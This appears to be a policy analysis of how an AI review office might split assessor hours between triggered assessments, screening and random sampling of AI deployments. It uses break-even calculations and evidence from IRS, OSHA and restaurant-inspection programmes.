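Evasion doesn't affect universal coverage because every deployment gets its 8 hours however its owner describes it. If owners keep more than about 43% of the flawed deployments from meeting the trigger criteria, the trigger finds fewer flaws than universal coverage. The threshold for screening is about 57%.

The example treats all flaws as equally harmful, which favours universal coverage if the trigger selects deployments that affect many people. It also assumes assessors stay equally alert whatever their caseload. The evidence on fatigue suggests this assumption favours universal coverage too.

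### The break-even point

The comparison between a trigger and universal coverage reduces to one condition. Let N be the number of deployments, F the number of flawed ones and H the assessor hours. The trigger flags n deployments and has a catch rate of c. Universal coverage gives each deployment H/N hours and finds F × d(H/N) flaws. The trigger gives each flagged deployment H/n hours and finds c × F × d(H/n). F appears on both sides and cancels, so the trigger wins when

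c × d(H/n) > d(H/N)

The trigger finds more flaws than universal coverage if its catch rate times the chance of finding a flaw in a flagged deployment exceeds the chance of finding one when the hours are spread over everything. With 40 hours per flagged deployment against 8 under universal coverage, that means c × 0.80 > 0.275, so the trigger needs a catch rate above about 34%. It would find more flaws even if it flagged only 28 of the 80 flawed deployments. Because F cancels, an overseer can use the condition without knowing how many deployments are flawed.

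False alarms increase the number of assessments, n, which leaves less time for each one. If the trigger still flagged 48 flawed deployments but also 500 sound ones, each assessment would get under 15 hours, and the assessors would find about 21 flaws, slightly fewer than under universal coverage. Whether a 60% catch rate is good therefore depends on how many sound deployments the trigger also flags.

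A larger budget favours universal coverage. When hours are very scarce, d(h) is nearly proportional to h, so a trigger beats universal coverage if it selects deployments any better than chance. As hours become plentiful, assessors find nearly every flaw they look for, and only the trigger's misses still affect the comparison. In the example, universal coverage matches the trigger at about 22,500 hours, nearly three times the budget, and matches screening at about 40,000 hours, five times the budget.

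The result also reverses when flaws are easy to see. If the constant is 4 hours instead of 24.85, an 8-hour assessment finds 86% of flaws, so universal coverage finds about 69. The trigger finds 48 and screening finds 64, which in each case is every flaw in the deployments flagged. Universal coverage finds more than the trigger when the constant is below about 9 hours, and more than screening when it is below about 5. Screening is still useful here if it is used to set how long each assessment takes instead of whether there is one. After the hour of screening, spending 16 hours on each flagged deployment and about 5 on each of the others would find about 74 flaws.

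Both kinds of flaw occur in practice. Anyone who reads the coding agent's list of permissions can see that it can delete a customer's database, so a short review of every agent is a good use of time. An assessor needs months of results and a way to compare applicants to find out whether the applicant ranker marks down people from certain districts, so an 8-hour review would mostly be wasted. An office could check permissions everywhere and test for bias only where a trigger or screening flags a possible problem.

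An office can estimate its own constant by planting invented deployments with known flaws, as suggested earlier for measuring fatigue, and recording how long assessors take to find each flaw. Ordinary records would make flaws look easier to find than they are, because they leave out the flaws nobody found.

### Checking what nobody flagged

An office that assesses only flagged deployments can learn how many flags were false alarms, but not how many flawed deployments the trigger missed, so it can't calculate its catch rate. To do that, it also has to assess a random sample of unflagged deployments. If managers choose the sample, or if the office waits for complaints, the sample will contain the cases that somebody already suspected.

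A small random sample gives only a loose upper limit on how many flawed deployments the triggers missed. The trigger-only design leaves 560 hours, enough for 40-hour checks of 14 of the 814 unflagged deployments, chosen at random. Suppose all 14 checks find nothing. If a share r of the unflagged deployments were flawed and the checks never missed a flaw, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^14, which falls to 5% when r is about 19%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the office therefore cannot rule out a rate near 19%, or about 157 missed deployments, although the real number is 32. Because a 40-hour check misses a fifth of flaws, the limit should be about 24%.

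The sample is also poor at revealing evasion. Without evasion, the 14 checks find no flawed deployments about 64% of the time. That falls only to about 52% when owners have worded their descriptions so that a third of the flawed deployments avoid the trigger.

When a larger sample turns up no problems, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks. Lowering it to 2% would take 150 checks, or 6,000 of the 8,000 hours.

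Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, face the same arithmetic in a different setting. They propose that independent auditors ask staff at AI companies to explain work that AI largely wrote, and stop the work if nobody understands it. They calculate how many random audits are needed to catch at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | Even chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
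|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Random checks therefore expose widespread failure but often miss rare faults, which auditors need clues to find. Bodkin and colleagues propose choosing some audits at random and others based on signs of risk. Auditors could drop a planned audit if the documents already show that staff understand the work, but they would have to carry out the random ones. An AI review office needs the same rule, because busy assessors will be tempted to skip random cases that look harmless, which are the cases the sample is meant to test.

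In the screening design, the office could divide its 7,000 hours among the 174 flagged deployments and 21 chosen at random from the 826 unflagged ones, at about 36 hours each. It would then find 49 flaws a year among the flagged deployments, compared with 51 without the sample. To estimate its catch rate, it would scale up the result from the 21 checks to all the unflagged deployments.

| Flaws found in 21 checks | Estimated flaws among the unflagged | Estimated catch rate |
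|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 39 | 56% |
| 2 | 79 | 38% |

The true catch rate is 80%, but no result from 21 checks would show that. The office should not change its screening form because of one year's sample. After three years it would have 63 checks, and if none found a problem, the limit would fall below 5%, provided that neither the deployments nor the form had changed much. Offices that use the same form could reach that number of checks sooner by pooling their samples.

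### Sampling in proportion to risk

The US tax agency, the IRS, has long run random and targeted checks side by side. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency draws about 15,000 tax returns a year at random, weighted to represent all taxpayers, and examines them almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to build the risk score that helps choose returns for ordinary audits. It does not use the ordinary audits for either purpose, because they cover only returns that already looked suspicious.

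Henderson and colleagues used IRS data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether a single set of audits could both collect unpaid tax and estimate the total underpaid. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment collected a lot of money but substantially biased the estimates of the total. Adding even a few random picks greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee that it was gone.

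Their own method picks returns by chance but gives riskier ones a higher chance. Each result then counts in inverse proportion to the chance of picking it. For an AI review office, the estimate would be

Missed flaws ≈ Σ 1/p

where the sum runs over the flaws that the random checks find, and p is the chance that the office would pick that deployment. Suppose that 126 of the 826 unflagged deployments were borderline at screening. The office checks 14 of these, or one in nine, and seven of the other 700, or one in 100. A flaw in the borderline group counts as nine missed flaws, and a flaw in the other group counts as 100.

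The office would find more flaws this way than with a plain random sample, because it would look mostly where flaws are more likely. But its estimate would be less stable, since a single flaw found in the low-risk group adds 100 to the total. Henderson and colleagues describe the same trade-off. An office that has never measured its misses should probably start with a plain random sample, which is easier to explain to the people it inspects, and move to weighted sampling after a few years.

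### Evidence from other inspectors

The example assumes that a trigger can pick out flawed deployments much better than chance. No study has measured this for AI, but inspectors in other fields have comparable data.

The most careful study looks at workplace inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In the 2000s, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Most local offices could not inspect a whole list, so software picked workplaces from it at random. Researchers could therefore compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not inspected.

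Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where an inspection was likely to reduce injuries most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries could have prevented nearly as many. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the same researchers explain that a bad safety record is an unreliable guide to current danger.

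The gain from better targeting is an estimate because OSHA never used these rules, though the researchers checked that the method would have worked with only the data OSHA had at the time. The random draw was also from lists of workplaces that already had high injury rates, so the study compares good targeting with rough targeting. A trigger's advantage over random inspection across the whole economy could be larger, but the study can't measure it.

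The 9% is also less certain than it looks. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, reports the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance. It found a 4% fall in serious injuries at inspected workplaces, which just missed statistical significance. That estimate is conservative because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the comparison group too.

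Targeted inspections can find problems at a higher rate than routine ones and still find fewer in total. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018) tested FINDER, a system that uses Google searches and location data to spot restaurants whose customers later look up symptoms of food poisoning. In two cities, 52.3% of the restaurants it flagged were unsafe, compared with 22.7% in routine inspections. But *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) notes that FINDER led to inspections of only 132 places, while the city carried out 9,495 routine inspections in the same period. At those rates, FINDER would have found about 70 unsafe restaurants and the routine inspections more than 2,000. Inspectors need both methods, because a dirty restaurant that has not yet made anyone ill prompts no symptom searches for FINDER to detect.

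Part of the value of targeting is deterrence. Texas scores industrial sites on their own environmental records and those of their owner's other sites. In *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026) built a model from data on 7,379 sites and simulated extra inspections at companies with several sites. Compared with untargeted inspections, targeting sites with bad records lowered the estimated social cost of pollution by 55.3%, and targeting owners with bad records lowered it by 76.2%. Most of the gain from targeting owners came from deterrence, because an owner caught at one site could expect inspectors at all the others, and much less came from better information about where to look.

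An AI review office could do the same with little extra work. If it finds that a department described a scoring tool as a filing tool, it could examine the department's other entries first. The department would then risk more than a single unwelcome assessment by giving a false description. The figures for Texas come from a simulation, though, and government departments don't respond to penalties as companies do.

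Inspectors at OSHA and in Texas can also compare their predictions with what happened, because employers have to report injuries and Texas has years of recorded violations. Most AI deployments have no such record, so an AI office will have to choose its first criteria largely by judgement. Its random checks will be more useful in those early years because they will provide some of the few results it can learn from.

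### The procedure in order

OSHA already uses a combined design. Its directive *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) covers workplaces with 20 or more employees outside construction and relies on injury reports that employers file every year. Inspectors work from four lists: workplaces with high injury rates, workplaces with high and rising rates, a random sample of those reporting low rates, and a random sample of those that filed no report. The third list tests whether the reports are accurate, and the fourth keeps employers from avoiding inspection by not filing.

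Between April 2023 and December 2024 the programme led to 652 inspections. Inspectors found more violations per visit than in OSHA's other planned inspections outside construction, but about the same number of serious ones. The targeting may therefore be less useful for finding the worst hazards than for finding violations in general, although the random lists probably also lowered the average.

For AI deployments, a similar procedure would have five steps.

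1. Register. The owner of each deployment enters it in a list with its purpose, the people it affects, the data it uses and what it can change. The half hour this takes is the owner's time, not the assessors'.
2. Screen. Somebody outside the owner's team spends about an hour on each entry, with the system's logs and permissions at hand. The form includes the question suggested earlier, about who would be hurt by an unnoticed error, which would bring up the bed forecaster.
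3. Assess. Experts examine every deployment the screener flags. They also examine every deployment that meets a legal trigger, such as the applicant ranker, whatever the screener concluded, so that a kind screener can't cancel a legal duty.
4. Sample. A computer draws some of the remaining deployments at random, and the same experts assess them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. Owners get short notice, so that they can't tidy up the system first.
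5. Revise. Once a year the office compares the flaws it found with the reasons for flagging, and adds or drops criteria.

The last step is difficult because a new criterion leaves fewer hours for the deployments already flagged. Suppose incident reports suggest that agents with permission to change live systems are often flawed. In the example, 60 of the unflagged deployments have that permission, and eight of those are flawed. If the office flags all 60, it has 234 deployments to assess at about 30 hours each, and it finds 50 flaws, one fewer than before. If only 30 deployments had the permission, with the same eight flawed, it would find 54. In this example, a new criterion increases the number of flaws found only if more than about 15% of the deployments it adds are flawed.

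Dropping a criterion can also help. If one criterion alone accounts for 40 flagged deployments and only two of them are flawed, the office would find 54 flaws without it, because assessors could spend longer on the rest. Few officials will want to drop it, since one of the two could later do harm in public. Lists of criteria therefore tend to grow. An office could limit this by fixing its assessment hours and requiring any addition to come with a proposal for what to remove.

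The office should also avoid revising the criteria based only on flagged cases. If it never assesses forecasting tools, it will never find a flawed one, and its records will seem to confirm that forecasting tools are safe. Chicago reduces this danger because its model decides only the order of routine inspections, so every restaurant still gets a visit, according to *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*. The IRS avoids it by building its score from the random sample alone.

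Each step can fail without anyone announcing it, so the office needs to know what to look for.

| Step | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Register | Invoices or login records show AI products that no entry mentions. One entry covers offices that do very different work. |
| Screen | Screeners flag nearly everything or nearly nothing. Departments with similar work have very different flag rates. |
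| Assess | Assessors miss planted faults. Systems go live before the assessment ends. Findings never change a system. |
| Sample | Managers postpone or swap the chosen cases. Random checks find flaws about as often as assessments of flagged cases do. |
| Revise | The list of criteria only grows, or changes only after a scandal. |

If random checks find flaws as often as the assessments selected by screening, screening is no better than choosing at random, and the office would do better to spend the 1,000 hours on assessments.

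### Objections to mixed designs

The main objection is that screening, like a trigger, usually starts from what the owner writes. An owner who can word a description to avoid a trigger can probably do the same on a screening form. In the example, evasion would reduce the number of flaws found from 51 to 34. That is still more than the other designs find, but only because the example assumes that owners evade screening no more often than they evade a trigger. A form with known cutoffs, like Canada's questionnaire, could be easier to evade.

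The Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy research group, has criticized targeting workplace inspections by injury rate alone. It argues that OSHA's data show inspectors visiting many firms that fully comply, while missing firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reports or whose dangerous conditions have not yet hurt anyone badly. An AI deployment that has been running for only a month could likewise be dangerous without having caused serious harm yet.

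OSHA addresses this by checking the reports. According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, it compared a random sample of employers' survey answers with the injury logs they had to keep, imposed large fines for inaccurate answers, and found little misreporting. But comparing an employer's own records can't reveal injuries that some employees never report to their employer. An AI office can similarly compare the screening form with the system's logs, but it would face a similar limit, because analysts who have never thought about patients on trolleys will leave them out of both.

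The AI Act would allow this kind of check for systems that providers exempt from the high-risk category. Under Article 80, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, national authorities "may perform appropriate checks" on these systems, drawing in particular on the EU database. That seems to let them pick exempted systems at random, though the wording doesn't require this. To find systems that nobody registered, authorities also need sources that the provider doesn't control, such as advertisements, procurement records and complaints.

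The example may also be too generous to screening, since nobody has shown that an hour's check can flag 80% of flawed AI deployments. But even if screening were no better than the trigger, with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 15%, the assessors would still find about 37 flaws instead of 38. The hour would be less worthwhile if flaws were easy to see, and so would screening that took a day.

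Random checks also bother people whose systems are harmless. *Risk-based regulation for all* (2022) reports a consensus among specialists that neither random inspection nor trying to inspect everything is a good option. The UK National Audit Office's *Hampton Implementation Reviews* (2007), a guide for reviewing regulators, treats a large share of random or routine inspections as a sign of poor practice, but it also calls for planned programmes to include a small random element to test the risk assessment. In the example, 21 of 826 unflagged deployments get a random check each year, so the owner of one can expect a check about every 40 years. That is a light burden, though the few owners who are chosen may disagree.

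Small organisations have a stronger objection to random sampling. A charity with 30 AI tools might have 25 unflagged ones, and two random checks a year would give it almost no information about its catch rate. It would do better to assess the unflagged tools in rotation, so that each gets a close look every few years, or to join a scheme in which many small organisations use the same form and pool their samples.

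An office that samples its own screening decisions also has an incentive to check fewer cases when it is under pressure, because every flaw it finds is evidence that its screening failed. The checks are safer if they are done by someone who doesn't run the screening, such as an internal auditor, with a minimum number fixed in advance and all results published.
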